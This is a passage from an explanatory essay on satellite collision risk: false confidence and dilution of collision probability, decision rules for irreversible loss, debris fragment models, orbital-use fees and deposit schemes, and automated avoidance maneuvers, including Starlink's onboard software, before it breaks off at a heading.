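### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues think dilution is a symptom of a wider problem with using probabilities to express what people know. The probabilities of "collision" and "no collision" must add up to 1. When poor data make the probability of a collision low, the probability of "no collision" must be high, so ignorance looks like confidence that the satellites are safe. They call it false confidence when a method regularly gives a high probability to a false statement.

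Their theorem says that every method of a very common kind does this for some statement. Let θ be the true value of an unknown quantity, such as the miss vector, and consider any method that turns data into a probability density for θ with a finite maximum. Then for any α and p between 0 and 1, there is a set A that does not contain θ but for which

Pr(Bel(A) ≥ 1 − α) ≥ p

Here Bel(A) is the probability that the method assigns to A, and Pr is the probability over repeated draws of the data. For example, with α = 0.01 and p = 0.99, there is a false statement to which the method assigns a probability of at least 99% in at least 99% of data sets.

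To prove this, let η be a number that the maximum of the density stays below with probability at least p, and consider a region around θ with area α/η. Whenever the maximum is below η, the region receives a probability of at most α, so the statement that θ lies outside it receives at least 1 − α, even though that statement is false.

The proof picks its false statement with knowledge of the true answer, which no analyst would do, so by itself it is weak evidence about satellites. The detection rates are much stronger evidence, because the size of the spacecraft fixes the collision circle in advance. Balch and colleagues calculated these rates for operators who act when the collision probability reaches 4.4 × 10⁻⁴, the threshold NASA used for high-risk events at the time. When the forecast error is ten times the combined radius of the two objects, an operator would detect 91% of impending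 direct hits. The rate falls to 65% at twenty times the radius and to zero at about 34 times. Ratios above ten are normal, since satellites are metres across and forecast errors are hundreds of metres.

Their remedy is to draw an ellipsoid around each predicted position, large enough to contain the true position with a chosen level of confidence, and to maneuver whenever the two ellipsoids come within the objects' combined radius of each other. Worse data make the ellipsoids larger and so lead to more caution. If each ellipsoid extends four standard deviations, it contains the true position 99.9% of the time, and operators would overlook at most 0.227% of real collisions. The guarantee holds only if the errors are unbiased, roughly follow a normal distribution and match the stated covariance.

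This approach also requires a wide separation between the objects. If both objects in the example contributed equally to the 1,000 m error, each ellipsoid would have a radius of 2.8 km, and the operator would have to act on any estimated miss below about 5.7 km. Balch and colleagues expect sensible operators to collect more tracking data first, which would shrink the ellipsoids.

### The Bayesian reply

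In Bayesian statistics, a probability expresses how strongly someone should believe a statement given what they know. On this view, a low Pc is correct when someone knows only that two objects are somewhere in a large volume of space, because such objects rarely collide. Similarly, in a raffle with 10,000 tickets, it is reasonable to give every ticket a 99.99% chance of losing, even though this means being almost certain that the winning ticket will lose.

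This is a good answer to the theorem, but it doesn't solve the operator's problem. Among 100,000 conjunctions like the one in the bottom row of the table, each with a Pc of 5 × 10⁻⁵, about five will end in a collision if Pc is accurate. An operator who acts only above 10⁻⁴ will avoid none of the five, even though the low Pc is correct for each of them. Bayesians and their critics are answering different questions. An operator who cares about a permanent loss needs both Pc, which estimates how many of the conjunctions will be collisions, and the detection rate, which is the share of collisions that the operator will catch.

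### Confidence distributions

Other statisticians accepted the complaint about Pc but rejected the remedy. Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, proposed replacing the Bayesian calculation with a confidence distribution. It asks how often the data would show a miss at least as large as the observed one if the true miss were δ:

C(δ) = Pr(estimated miss ≥ observed miss, given a true miss of δ)

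Setting δ to the combined radius gives the confidence in a collision. In the worked example, this confidence rises as the data get worse, from about 0.0004 when the error is 50 m to 0.37 at 141 m and 0.98 at 1,000 m.

A simulation tested the method on two satellites that barely collide, with a combined radius of 2 and a true miss distance of 1.99. It generated 100,000 data sets for each noise level. As the noise increased, the Bayesian method assigned a higher probability to a miss, even though the satellites collide. The confidence distribution gave more than 95% confidence in a miss for only 5% of the data sets, which is the error rate it should have.

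In *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!*, Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021) replied that confidence distributions also suffer from false confidence. They are reliable for one-sided statements, such as "the miss distance is less than 2", but not for others. If the true miss distance is 2, a confidence distribution can give high confidence to the false statement that the distance is either below 1.5 or above 2.5. Martin and colleagues conceded, however, that satellite operators need only one-sided statements.

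That concession largely settles the matter for collision avoidance. *Overcoming Dilution of Collision Probability in Satellite Conjunction Analysis via Confidence Distribution* (2025) goes further and argues that there is no need to prevent false confidence about every possible statement. It also criticizes the mathematics of belief that Balch and colleagues prefer, because it would assign zero belief to a collision half the time when two satellites are about to graze each other. This would be a serious flaw if a maneuver required positive belief in a collision, but Balch and colleagues recommend acting whenever a collision is still plausible, and their ellipsoids apply that rule.

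Neither remedy produces a probability of collision. The confidence of 0.98 in the bottom row of the table means that the data are too poor to rule out a collision, not that one is almost certain. An operator who wants to multiply the chance of a loss by its cost still needs something like Pc.

### What more caution would cost

Hejduk and colleagues tested how much extra work two cautious rules would create, using about 11,000 conjunctions from 2017 and 2018 involving twelve NASA spacecraft near 700 km. The maximum-Pc rule shrinks the covariance until Pc peaks and uses the peak value. In the worked example, it would replace 5 × 10⁻⁵ with 9 × 10⁻⁴. The overlap rule requires action if the collision circle touches an ellipse drawn to contain the true miss 95% of the time. The table gives the number of events in the dilution region that would require a maneuver.

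| Days before closest approach | Ordinary Pc | Maximum Pc | Ellipse overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59 | 111 | 378 |
| 2 | 48 | 95 | 364 |
| 1 | 33 | 75 | 335 |

The maximum-Pc rule roughly doubles the ordinary number of maneuvers, and the overlap rule multiplies it by six to ten. Waiting for better data from the third day to the last cuts the ordinary number almost in half, but reduces the number under the overlap rule by only about a tenth.

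The burden was even greater in a larger comparison. In *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability*, Elkantassi, Chavez-Demoulini and colleagues (2025) examined 76,225 conjunctions from NASA's records, using data from about 12 hours before the pass. They calculated a p-value, which measures how compatible the data are with a collision, and proved that Pc can never exceed it. Pc exceeded 10⁻⁴ in 315 cases, while the p-value exceeded it in 11,576, about 37 times as many. Raising the p-value threshold to 0.1 reduced the count to 5,246 but missed 79 of the 315 cases flagged by Pc. Morris and colleagues report NASA's preliminary estimate that a similar test would require only about eight times as many maneuvers. The gap suggests that the burden depends heavily on which conjunctions and which version of the test are used.

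Hejduk and colleagues conclude that operators should treat a diluted Pc like any other. Maneuvers interrupt a satellite's work and carry risks of their own, such as a stuck thruster, so they want clear evidence of danger before making one. They also point out that about 95% of the objects large enough to end a mission are too small to track. Operators already accept the risk from those, and an object with a very uncertain position is not much different. Hejduk and Snow add that if the data are too poor to assess a conjunction, they are also too poor to show which burn would make it safer.

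Balch and colleagues call this "an ill-advised tolerance to blind risk". The NASA study shows convincingly that the overlap rule is impractical with current tracking, but it measured workload, not collisions, so it cannot show that the extra maneuvers would have been useless. The comparison with untracked debris also counts only lost missions. Tracked objects usually shatter a satellite rather than just disable it, so they cause more of the lasting damage to an orbit than their 5% share implies, and operators can avoid them, unlike untracked debris. Where it is available, better tracking of the few objects that matter in a given week would answer both sides' objections.

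### Adding up the risk of many conjunctions

A risk that is negligible in one conjunction may not be negligible over a satellite's life, or across a fleet. If collisions in different conjunctions are independent, the chance of at least one among N of them is the aggregate Pc:

Pc,agg = 1 − (1 − Pc,1)(1 − Pc,2) … (1 − Pc,N)

For small probabilities, the aggregate is close to the sum of the individual probabilities. A thousand conjunctions at 5 × 10⁻⁵ each give an aggregate probability of 4.9%, although none would trigger a maneuver under the usual rule.

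Morris and colleagues calculated that the Hubble Space Telescope's aggregate collision probability (Pc) from 2021 to 2024 was about 0.012. Hubble cannot maneuver, so they estimated how much the aggregate would have fallen if it could. Using the data available one day before each conjunction, they replaced every Pc above 10⁻⁴ with 3.1 × 10⁻⁶, to represent the risk left after a successful maneuver. This removed only 32% of the aggregate. Almost all of the remaining 68% came from conjunctions with a Pc below 10⁻⁴.

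They repeated the exercise for three other spacecraft and also calculated the average chance of detecting a direct hit.

| Spacecraft | Aggregate Pc removed | Average chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Terra | 91% | 71% |
| Fermi | 46% | 39% |
| NOAA 20 | 67% | 70% |

The two measures agree fairly well for NOAA 20, but for Terra the aggregate makes avoidance look much more effective. The same rule also protects some spacecraft much better than others. For Fermi, an operator who maneuvers only when the collision probability reaches 10⁻⁴ would miss most collisions, even with tracked objects. A p-value threshold of 0.1 would catch about 90% of such collisions for any of the spacecraft, but would require more maneuvers.

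It is tempting to read Hubble's 0.012 as a frequency, so that 12 in 1,000 telescopes like it would suffer a collision over the same period. Morris and colleagues argue that this is unjustified, because of an assumption hidden in the Pc formula. The covariance describes how estimates would scatter around the true miss if people could repeat the tracking many times. Pc needs the reverse, the distribution of true misses given one estimate. Bayes' theorem converts one into the other:

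f(y | ŷ) ∝ f(ŷ | y) f(y)

Here y is the true miss, ŷ is the estimate, and f(y) is the prior, or how likely each miss is before anyone looks at the data. The standard formula follows only if f(y) is constant, so that every point in the conjunction plane is equally likely. A constant prior may be a fair way to express ignorance, but Pc is a frequency only if real misses are also spread evenly, and nobody has established that they are.

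The assumption may be roughly right for unrelated objects. If their orbits cross at random, as in the gas model behind the CRASH Clock, misses within a few kilometres should be spread almost evenly. The assumption is harder to defend for constellations whose operators control the spacing. Morris and colleagues compared the aggregate with a NASA model that estimates collision rates from the density of traffic. The two roughly agreed for NOAA 20, but the aggregate was much higher for the Earth-observation satellite ICESat-2. Morris and colleagues had expected any error in the aggregate to make it too low. The comparison does not show which estimate was wrong, and the model runs used slightly different orbits from the real ones.

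An aggregate collision probability can show that many small risks add up, but it is weak evidence of how many satellites a fleet will lose. Morris and colleagues suggest estimating the collision rate without maneuvers separately and multiplying it by the share of collisions that avoidance would miss. Calculating that share requires no prior, but it assumes that the sensor errors are known and that every maneuver works. Neither method covers untracked debris.

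### What to pass on with the number

Software that receives only a Pc of 5 × 10⁻⁵ cannot distinguish good evidence of a miss from a lack of evidence. The standard message for reporting a conjunction already has fields for most of the missing information. According to *Early Prediction of Satellite Collision Probability Using a Hybrid TCN-Transformer Model* (2026), these include the time of creation, both covariances, information about the observations and the modelling assumptions. A designer should pass these to the program that makes the decision, along with Pc and the highest Pc that the data could have produced. If that maximum is below the threshold for action, a low Pc is no reason to dismiss the event.

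The age of the data means both the time since sensors last observed each object and the age of the message, because a new message may use old tracking data. The program must also account for how much time remains before it has to commit to a maneuver and whether another observation will arrive by then.

The stated covariance can be wrong. *Satellite Conjunction “Probability,” “Possibility,” and “Plausibility”* (Hejduk and Snow, 2019) reports that covariances from the US military's catalogue do not always match the real errors. NASA compares past predictions for an object with where it later turned out to be, and uses the differences to calculate a range of Pc values instead of one. The French space agency CNES, which had less history, multiplies both covariances by factors between 0.5 and 3 and looks at all the results. Such checks matter most when an event looks safe. In the worked example,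 a stated error of 50 m gives a Pc of 7 × 10⁻⁶, but if the true error is 100 m, Pc should be 7 × 10⁻⁴, about a hundred times higher and well over the action line.

The description of the model should include the hard-body radius, since doubling it roughly quadruples Pc. In the records that Elkantassi and colleagues studied, 503 conjunctions had a Pc above 10⁻⁴ with a standard radius of 20 m, but only 318 did with radii matched to each mission. The description should also include any assumption of straight paths and normally distributed errors, so that the program can reject a Pc from a slow encounter to which the formula does not apply.

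## Deciding how much weight a permanent loss should get

The operator, or whoever writes the operator's software, has to decide whether to maneuver based on both the probability of a collision and how much a collision would matter compared with the downsides of avoiding it. The second is hard to judge when the loss is permanent and much of it falls on other people.

### A price, a limit or a ban

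A decision-maker can treat a permanent loss in three common ways. The first is to assign the loss a penalty, multiply it by the probability of the loss, and add the result to the action's other penalties. The second is to set a limit on that probability and choose the action with the lowest penalty that stays within it. The third is to ban every action that might cause the loss.

Suppose a spacecraft operator has three choices when another object is due to pass close by, with the losses from each measured in arbitrary units. Choices that involve a burn still leave some risk, because a thruster can stick or the new path can cross another object.

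| Choice | Cost | Remaining chance of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Small burn | 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Large burn | 20 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

If a collision means a loss of L, the expected loss from each choice is the loss from the choice itself plus L times the remaining probability of a collision. Waiting has the lowest expected loss when L is below about 5,100, the small burn when L is between 5,100 and 4.75 million, and the large burn above that.

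With a limit of 10⁻⁵, the operator would choose the small burn without estimating L. But choosing a limit still implies a value for L. Tightening the limit from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁶ would take 19 more units and reduce the risk by 4 × 10⁻⁶, which is worthwhile only if L is at least 4.75 million. A limit on each decision also does not cap the total risk. If each of Starlink's 207,152 maneuvers in the six months to May 2026 had left a risk of 10⁻⁶, the expected number of collisions would have been about 0.2.

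A ban on any risk of permanent loss rules out all three choices, including waiting. If L is infinite, every choice has an infinite expected loss, so a risk of one in a billion looks no better than a risk of one in two. The operator could instead always pick the lowest probability of permanent loss and consider other losses only to break ties. That rule gives an answer, but the operator would have to use any amount of propellant for the slightest reduction in risk, and a satellite that runs out cannot avoid the next object.

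Bans work better on specific actions that have a harmless alternative. Salter (2026) notes in *The tragedy of the orbital commons* that Russia blew up one of its own satellites in 2021, scattering more than 1,500 trackable fragments. The next year the United States pledged never to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, and 155 countries voted at the United Nations to do the same. A country that doesn't run such a test creates no debris, so the ban leaves it with a safe option.

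### The value of waiting to learn

An expected-cost sum can also mislead if it treats a decision as now or never. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area. Development destroys the area for good, but a preserved area can still be developed later. If people expect to learn more about what the area is worth, preservation has an extra value, called option value, that a comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, showing that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will choose the irreversible action too often. Both results hold even if the planner doesn't dislike risk.

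Suppose that acting now brings a benefit of 10 but has a 20% chance of causing permanent damage of 40. Acting is worth 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 2, so it looks better than doing nothing. But if the decision-maker can first find out, at a loss of c, whether the damage would happen, they can act in the 80% of cases where it is safe and hold back in the rest. This is worth 0.8 × 10 − c = 8 − c, so waiting is better than acting now if c is below 6.

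Waiting is worth 6 because it offers a one-in-five chance of avoiding a net loss of 30, and this value depends on the damage being permanent. If repairs could limit the damage to 10, acting in the bad case would break even. Acting now would then be worth 8, and waiting would add no value.

Waiting is also worth less if the information is poor or the opportunity might disappear. If the investigation detects the danger only half the time but never raises a false alarm, it is worth at most 3. If it always detects the danger but there is a 20% chance that the opportunity will disappear in the meantime, it is worth at most 4.4. Once that chance exceeds 75%, acting now is better even if the investigation is free.

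Later economists found that the prospect of learning doesn't always favor caution. Larry Epstein gave a general condition in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980). Let x be the size of the first action, such as the amount of pollution released, and let J(x, π) be the best value the decision-maker can expect afterward, given their later beliefs π. Better information spreads the possible later beliefs further apart. This lowers the best x if the slope ∂J/∂x is concave in π and raises it if the slope is convex. If the slope is neither, better information can raise or lower the best x.

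Expecting to learn more later can strengthen or weaken the case for caution now, as *Decision-Making Under Scientific Uncertainty* (Gollier and Treich, 2003) shows. Suppose that damage depends on total pollution released over time. Releasing less now leaves more room to respond to bad news. But people who know more later will also be able to respond better, which makes the future less dangerous and weakens the case for sacrifices today. In a standard model without a strict irreversibility constraint, expecting to learn more justifies lower emissions now only if relative risk aversion is below 1. Relative risk aversion measures how much people dislike proportional gambles with their consumption, and many estimates put it above 1.

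Caution can be irreversible too. A satellite that moves early to avoid a possible collision uses propellant it cannot recover, so both moving and waiting rule out some later choices. Arrow and Fisher's argument for delaying an irreversible choice works best when the information will arrive whatever people do. If people can learn only by acting, a small trial may keep more options open than waiting.

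### Gambles that can end in ruin

Some writers think that costs and benefits should not be summed at all when the possible loss is ruin, meaning a loss that leaves no way to continue, because even a small risk of ruin grows large with repetition. If an action has a chance p of causing ruin each time, the chance of surviving n repetitions is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 10⁻⁴, that is about 37% after 10,000 repetitions and 0.7% after 50,000. *The Precautionary Principle* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) concludes that where harm could be both irreversible and system-wide, people should not act without near-certainty that the action is safe, however large the benefits.

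In the three-state satellite model, the satellite loses a day's reward if it dodges and risks a wreck with probability q if it waits. Always waiting is worth 1/(1 − γ(1 − q)), where γ is the daily discount factor, and always dodging is worth 1/(1 − γ²), so dodging is better exactly when q > 1 − γ. With γ at 0.999, the satellite should dodge if the daily risk exceeds one in a thousand. As γ approaches 1, the acceptable risk falls to zero, because any fixed daily risk will eventually wreck a satellite that could otherwise have worked forever.

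Real satellites wear out. One with five years left would lose at most about 1,800 days' reward in a collision. If it faces a single risky day, giving up that day's reward to avoid a collision isn't worthwhile when the risk is below about 1 in 1,800.

The survival formula also assumes that the risk never falls. If the risk starts at 10⁻⁴ and halves with each repetition, the total risk never exceeds 2 × 10⁻⁴, however many repetitions there are. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strict precautionary rule forbids every course of action, because regulation and inaction both create risks. Taleb and colleagues try to avoid this problem by confining their rule to system-wide ruin, but the rule then depends heavily on which losses count as ruin.

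A related dispute is over which average to use. Ole Peters (2019), in *The ergodicity problem in economics*, uses a coin toss that raises a player's wealth by 50% or cuts it by 40%. Average wealth across many players grows by 5% per toss, but a typical player has only about 0.5% of their starting wealth after 100 tosses. Peters concludes that economists should look at growth over time rather than averages across players. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) replied in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* that standard theory averages the satisfaction people get from money, not the money itself. Someone whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of their wealth would refuse the bet.

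Losing one satellite wouldn't ruin a company with thousands. Even a cascade of collisions would probably leave rockets able to launch and many orbits usable, at a higher cost. The loss is better described as very large but finite, and an operator can include it in a calculation as long as the calculation covers the whole series of decisions.

### What a maneuver threshold implies about costs

Let C be the cost of a maneuver and L the cost of a collision. Waiting has an expected cost of Pc × L, and moving costs C if it removes the whole risk. The operator should therefore move when

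Pc > C/L

Satellite operators usually maneuver when the probability of a collision exceeds 10⁻⁴, which implies that they consider a collision 10,000 times as bad as a maneuver. SpaceX's threshold for Starlink is 3 × 10⁻⁷, which implies a ratio of about 3.3 million.

*Bonds improve post mission disposal compliance and the sustainability of low Earth orbit* (Brownhall, Kaffine and colleagues, 2026) gives figures that imply an average satellite costs about $2.9 million. If that were the whole loss, these ratios mean that an operator with a threshold of 10⁻⁴ would pay up to about $290 for a maneuver, and one with a threshold of 3 × 10⁻⁷ less than a dollar. Even an automated maneuver probably costs more than that, so SpaceX is more likely to be counting other losses, such as the danger that debris would pose to the rest of its fleet, or allowing for errors in Pc.

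The rule assumes Pc is a true probability, which is doubtful when the tracking data are poor. It also assumes that the operator cares only about the average cost and that moving creates no new risk. If a maneuver leaves a collision risk r, the condition becomes Pc − r > C/L. Morris and colleagues assumed a remaining risk of 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ in their study of Hubble. With a risk that large, moving when Pc is 3 × 10⁻⁷ would make a collision more likely, so a low threshold makes sense only for an operator whose maneuvers are very accurate.

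The simple rule also leaves out option value. Suppose that C is 1, L is 10,000, and Pc is 2 × 10⁻⁴ two days before the pass. Pc is twice the threshold, so under the rule the operator should move. But better tracking may arrive before the last chance to maneuver, half a day before the pass. A burn then must be about four times as large, because the satellite has less time to drift from its old path, so assume C rises to 4. If there is a 90% chance that the new data will rule out a collision and a 10% chance that they will raise Pc to 2 × 10⁻³, waiting has an expected loss of 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, compared with 1 for moving now, so waiting is better. If no new data will arrive, waiting has an expected loss of 2 and the operator should move now.

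A program that compares each new Pc with a fixed number can't make this distinction. It also needs to know when the next observation will come, and to estimate how much the new data are likely to change Pc and how much more propellant a later burn would need.

### Counting the fragments

So far L has been the same for every collision, but some collisions would damage the orbit far more than others. *Consideration of Collision "Consequence" in Satellite Conjunction Assessment and Risk Analysis* (Hejduk, Laporte and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to account for this. The group, which included researchers from NASA and the French space agency CNES, used a NASA model based on laboratory impacts and known collisions.

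The model first compares the energy of the impact with the mass of the heavier object. Both objects break up completely if

mV²/(2M) > 40,000 J/kg

where m and M are the masses of the lighter and heavier objects in kilograms and V is their relative speed in metres per second. NASA calls this a catastrophic collision. In a non-catastrophic one, the lighter object breaks up but the heavier one suffers only a crater. The number of fragments longer than ℓ metres is then

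N = 0.1 × P⁰·⁷⁵ × ℓ⁻¹·⁷¹

where P is m + M for a catastrophic collision. For a non-catastrophic one, Hejduk and colleagues use m times the speed in kilometres per second.

If a 1 kg object hits an 800 kg satellite at 10 km/s, the impact energy is 62,500 J per kilogram of satellite. The satellite breaks up, and the formula gives about 770 pieces over 10 cm. At 5 km/s, the energy is 15,625 J/kg and the formula gives about 17 pieces.

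The lower figure of 17 is probably too small. In October 2011 NASA's debris newsletter published a clarification called *Proper Implementation of the 1998 NASA Breakup Model*, and later versions of the model square the speed in the non-catastrophic case. That raises the count to about 57, still far below 770. The count for the catastrophic collision doesn't change.

The model is rough in other ways. For these two objects, the predicted number of fragments jumps several-fold at exactly 8 km/s, though real damage is unlikely to change so abruptly. For the 2009 collision between satellites of about 900 and 560 kg, the formula predicts about 1,200 pieces over 10 cm. That is roughly half the number eventually catalogued, although some catalogued pieces may be smaller than 10 cm. Diserens compared the model with recent break-ups in a doctoral thesis at the University of Southampton and found it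 predicts too many large fragments and too few small ones.

Operators usually don't know the mass of the other object, since about 80% of conjunctions involve a piece of debris. Hejduk and colleagues estimate it from drag. Tracking gives the ballistic coefficient, which is the drag coefficient times the frontal area divided by the mass. The strength of the radar echo gives a rough area, and the drag coefficient of debris is probably between 2.1 and 3.0, so only the mass is unknown. To allow for errors, they drew 100,000 random combinations of these values for each of about 14,000 conjunctions. At the 95% confidence level, a collision would produce fewer than 200 pieces over 5 cm in about half of the conjunctions and several thousand in the rest.

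In *An Operational Algorithm for Evaluating Satellite Collision Consequence*, Lechtenberg tested a refined algorithm on 371 very small satellites of known mass. The median mass estimate was too low for 64% of them. Lechtenberg therefore recommends the 99.9th percentile, which was too low for only 0.5%. Even with this cautious estimate, about 69% of 9,652 past conjunctions involving three NASA satellites near 700 km would have been non-catastrophic if they had ended in collision. The share falls to about 52% if the energy threshold for a catastrophic collision is halved to include impacts that disable a satellite without breaking it up.

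Hejduk and colleagues proposed raising the collision probability (Pc) threshold by a factor of about 3 to 10 for non-catastrophic collisions in low or highly elliptical orbits. An operator who normally moves a satellite when Pc reaches 10⁻⁴ would then wait until it reached between 3 × 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. The threshold would stay the same for catastrophic collisions and for all collisions in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up, where even a small amount of debris can threaten many satellites for years.

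The size of the change comes from an analogy with satellites that have difficulty maneuvering, not from an estimate of costs. Either kind of collision could destroy the operator's mission, so the difference in L must come from the debris. Under the C/L rule, a threefold change implies that debris from a catastrophic collision does about twice as much harm as the loss of the satellite, and a tenfold change implies nine times as much. If the 10⁻⁴ threshold already accounts for that harm, relaxing it for minor collisions is reasonable. But if operators originally set it to protect their own satellites, they should keep it for minor collisions and lower it to between 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁵ for catastrophic ones.

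NASA uses the method more narrowly than the 2017 proposal suggested. According to *Step 2*, NASA's guide to assessing close approaches, analysts pay attention to those with a collision probability above 10⁻⁷ and call for action above 10⁻⁴. They generally assume that any collision would end the mission. The fragment count matters when an operator can avoid only one of several simultaneous close approaches, or when NASA warns that two pieces of debris may collide. An event typically counts as significant only if it would produce at least 50 to 100 pieces.

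A fragment count also leaves out how long the pieces will stay up, which depends mainly on altitude. The harm also spreads beyond the altitude of the collision. Hejduk and colleagues report that more than half of the collision events for a group of NASA satellites at 705 km involved debris from two break-ups, at 790 and 865 km. A better measure would combine the time the fragments spend at each altitude with the number of satellites they would endanger there.

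### Harm to other operators

A company that uses its own costs for C and L will take too little care, because it doesn't pay for most of the damage its debris does to others. The same problem affects decisions about how many satellites to launch and whether to save fuel for bringing them down. Economists call orbit a common-pool resource because, like a fishery, it is open to almost everyone, but each user leaves less for the rest.

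The World Economic Forum projects that debris will cost the space industry a total of between $25.8 billion and $42.3 billion from 2025 to 2035, but a regulator who wants to set a charge needs to know how much harm one more satellite would add.

Rao, Burgess and Kaffine (2020), in *Orbital-use fees could more than quadruple the value of the space industry*, estimated this with a combined model of debris and satellite economics. They proposed a yearly fee on each satellite in orbit, equal to the cost of the collision risk it imposes on others. The best fee would have started at about $14,900 in 2020 and risen roughly 14% a year to about $235,000 in 2040. By then the industry's long-run value would be around $3 trillion, compared with $600 billion without the fee.

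Much of the gain from a fee comes from having fewer satellites in orbit. Without a fee, companies keep launching until the risk of collision makes another satellite unprofitable, so anything that makes orbit safer attracts more launches. In the model, even free removal of half of all debris every year would recover at most 9.5% of the value lost to overcrowding, and in some cases it would make matters worse.

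The dollar figures are much less reliable than this mechanism. Rao and colleagues describe their projections as order-of-magnitude approximations. They had no data from the huge constellations that now dominate low Earth orbit, and they used one fee for all satellites regardless of altitude. They also assumed there would be no runaway debris growth, so they probably underestimated the benefits of a fee.

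A correct fee would not necessarily prevent runaway growth in orbital debris. *The Economics of Orbit Use* (Rao and Rondina, 2022) found that such growth can occur even when companies account for the full risk they impose on other satellites. A fee lets companies cause damage whenever the benefits are large enough, even if the damage lasts for centuries. A regulator who wants to rule out runaway growth would therefore also need to limit the number of objects at each altitude.

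Salter raises two practical objections to fees of this kind. Regulators would have to know how far the present market is from an efficient one, which is very hard to work out, and even if they knew, they might have little incentive to set the right fee.

A refundable deposit requires less information. *Could a $200K bond for satellites paid before launch prevent a space junk disaster* (Pultarova, 2026) describes a proposal by Brownhall and colleagues in which an operator would pay the deposit before launch and get it back with interest after disposing of the satellite properly. Between 2010 and 2024, only 40% of satellites in orbits too high for drag to clear them in time were brought down.

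The deposit has to outweigh what an operator earns by using its last fuel to keep working instead of coming down. Brownhall and colleagues calculate the necessary amount as

b* = A × [(1 − βᴸ)/(1 − β)] × βᵀ

where A is the satellite's yearly revenue, T is the length of its mission in years, L is here the number of working years it gives up to save fuel for disposal, and β is 1/(1 + r) for an interest rate r. If a satellite earns $1 million a year for five years and has to retire three months early, b* is about $200,000 at an interest rate of 5%.

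In 25-year simulations, a deposit of $200,000 per satellite reduced the mass of satellites abandoned each year by more than a third and raised economic welfare by up to 27%. Deposits above $750,000 reduced that mass by about 80%, and increasing them further made little difference. When only a fifth of the market had to pay, the number of abandoned satellites fell by up to 18%, but the benefit shrank if customers switched to operators who paid no deposit.

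These results depend on an assumed relationship between deposit size and the share of operators who comply. Under the paper's formula, compliance would rise from 45% for a very small deposit to 74% at a quarter of b* and 95% at b*. Brownhall and colleagues did not measure this response in a working deposit scheme, and they acknowledge that some companies might treat a lost deposit as a normal business expense. A company could also go bankrupt before its satellites retire, and the model leaves out random failures that make disposal impossible.

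A $200,000 deposit would lower the C/L threshold in a conjunction, because an operator whose satellite broke up could not bring it down and would lose the money. But the threshold would fall by only about 7%, since the deposit is about 7% of the cost of an average satellite. A yearly fee would not directly change the threshold if the operator owed the same amount whether or not it moved the satellite. To make operators maneuver more carefully, a regulator would have to charge for the collision itself, in proportion to the debris it creates and how long it stays in orbit.

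## Letting satellites choose and carry out their own avoidance maneuvers

An operator that has chosen a threshold still has to apply it to every close pass, early enough for a burn to work. Most operators have people do this, but SpaceX leaves it almost entirely to software on its Starlink satellites.

### From warning to burn

Most warnings come from the US Space Force's 19th Space Defense Squadron. Every eight hours it checks operators' planned paths against its catalogue of tracked objects, typically for the week ahead, and sends the operators a message about each close pass. In *Automating Maneuvers*, Newman and Hejduk (2024) call this step screening and the later steps risk assessment and mitigation. The table shows who does each step.

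| Task | NASA's uncrewed spacecraft | ESA | Starlink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find close passes | US military | US military | US military and SpaceX's own sensors |
| Assess the risk | Analysts | Analysts | Onboard software |
| Choose a maneuver | Mission team | Several ground teams | Onboard software |
| Check the new path | US military screens it again | Ground teams | Onboard software |
| Start the burn | Commands from the ground | Commands from the ground | Onboard software |

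Newman and Hejduk advise checking the geometry of the pass and the quality of the tracking data as well as the probability of collision (Pc), since a maneuver based on poor data can increase the danger.

According to ESA's *Automating collision avoidance*, a typical satellite in low Earth orbit gets hundreds of alerts a week. Most stop being a concern as tracking improves, but about two a week for each ESA satellite require hours of an analyst's time. ESA's *Software technologies supporting CREAM* adds that each satellite can expect more than one avoidance maneuver a year, and that experts must be available day and night to weigh more than 20 parameters and constraints. CREAM is ESA's project to automate this work. In August 2025, ESA's *CREAM* described a prototype that issued alerts and designed maneuvers but still ran on the ground. ESA was preparing tests in orbit.

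*Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations*, a 2023 paper by Hejduk, Miller and colleagues, including NASA and SpaceX engineers, describes how Starlink satellites plan and carry out their own avoidance maneuvers. About every ten minutes, software on each satellite recalculates the satellite's position and predicts its path for the next 48 hours. The software plans any burns needed to stay in the assigned slot, then checks the path against uploaded data on nearby objects. SpaceX requests messages about everything in a very large volume around each satellite, so the software can also test alternative paths. If a pass is too risky, the software changes the path until it finds a safe one. Only the collision-avoidance part of the program can change plans for the next 12 hours.

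SpaceX has since added its own tracking. Its *Stargaze* describes a system that spots passing objects using nearly 30,000 star trackers, the cameras satellites use to work out their orientation. The system can produce new warnings within minutes.

Hejduk and colleagues think people put too much weight on whether the computer is in orbit, since a computer on the ground could do the same job for a satellite in constant contact with it. It matters more whether the operator shares its plans with others and whether a person has to approve each plan.

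The timing of that approval strongly affects how long the process takes. In *A Modular and Scalable Collision Avoidance System for Enhanced Satellite Autonomy*, Oliveira, Lourenço and colleagues compare four designs in ESA-funded work. In the first, which is the traditional design, the ground does everything. In the second, the ground uploads a maneuver and the onboard software decides at the last moment whether the satellite still needs it. In the third, the software can combine several uploaded maneuvers, and in the fourth, it assesses the risk and designs the maneuver entirely by itself. They rejected a further option, in which the software designs a maneuver and waits for ground approval, because it takes nearly as long as doing all the work on the ground. People can keep control without this delay by approving a set of maneuvers in advance.

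### The Starlink record

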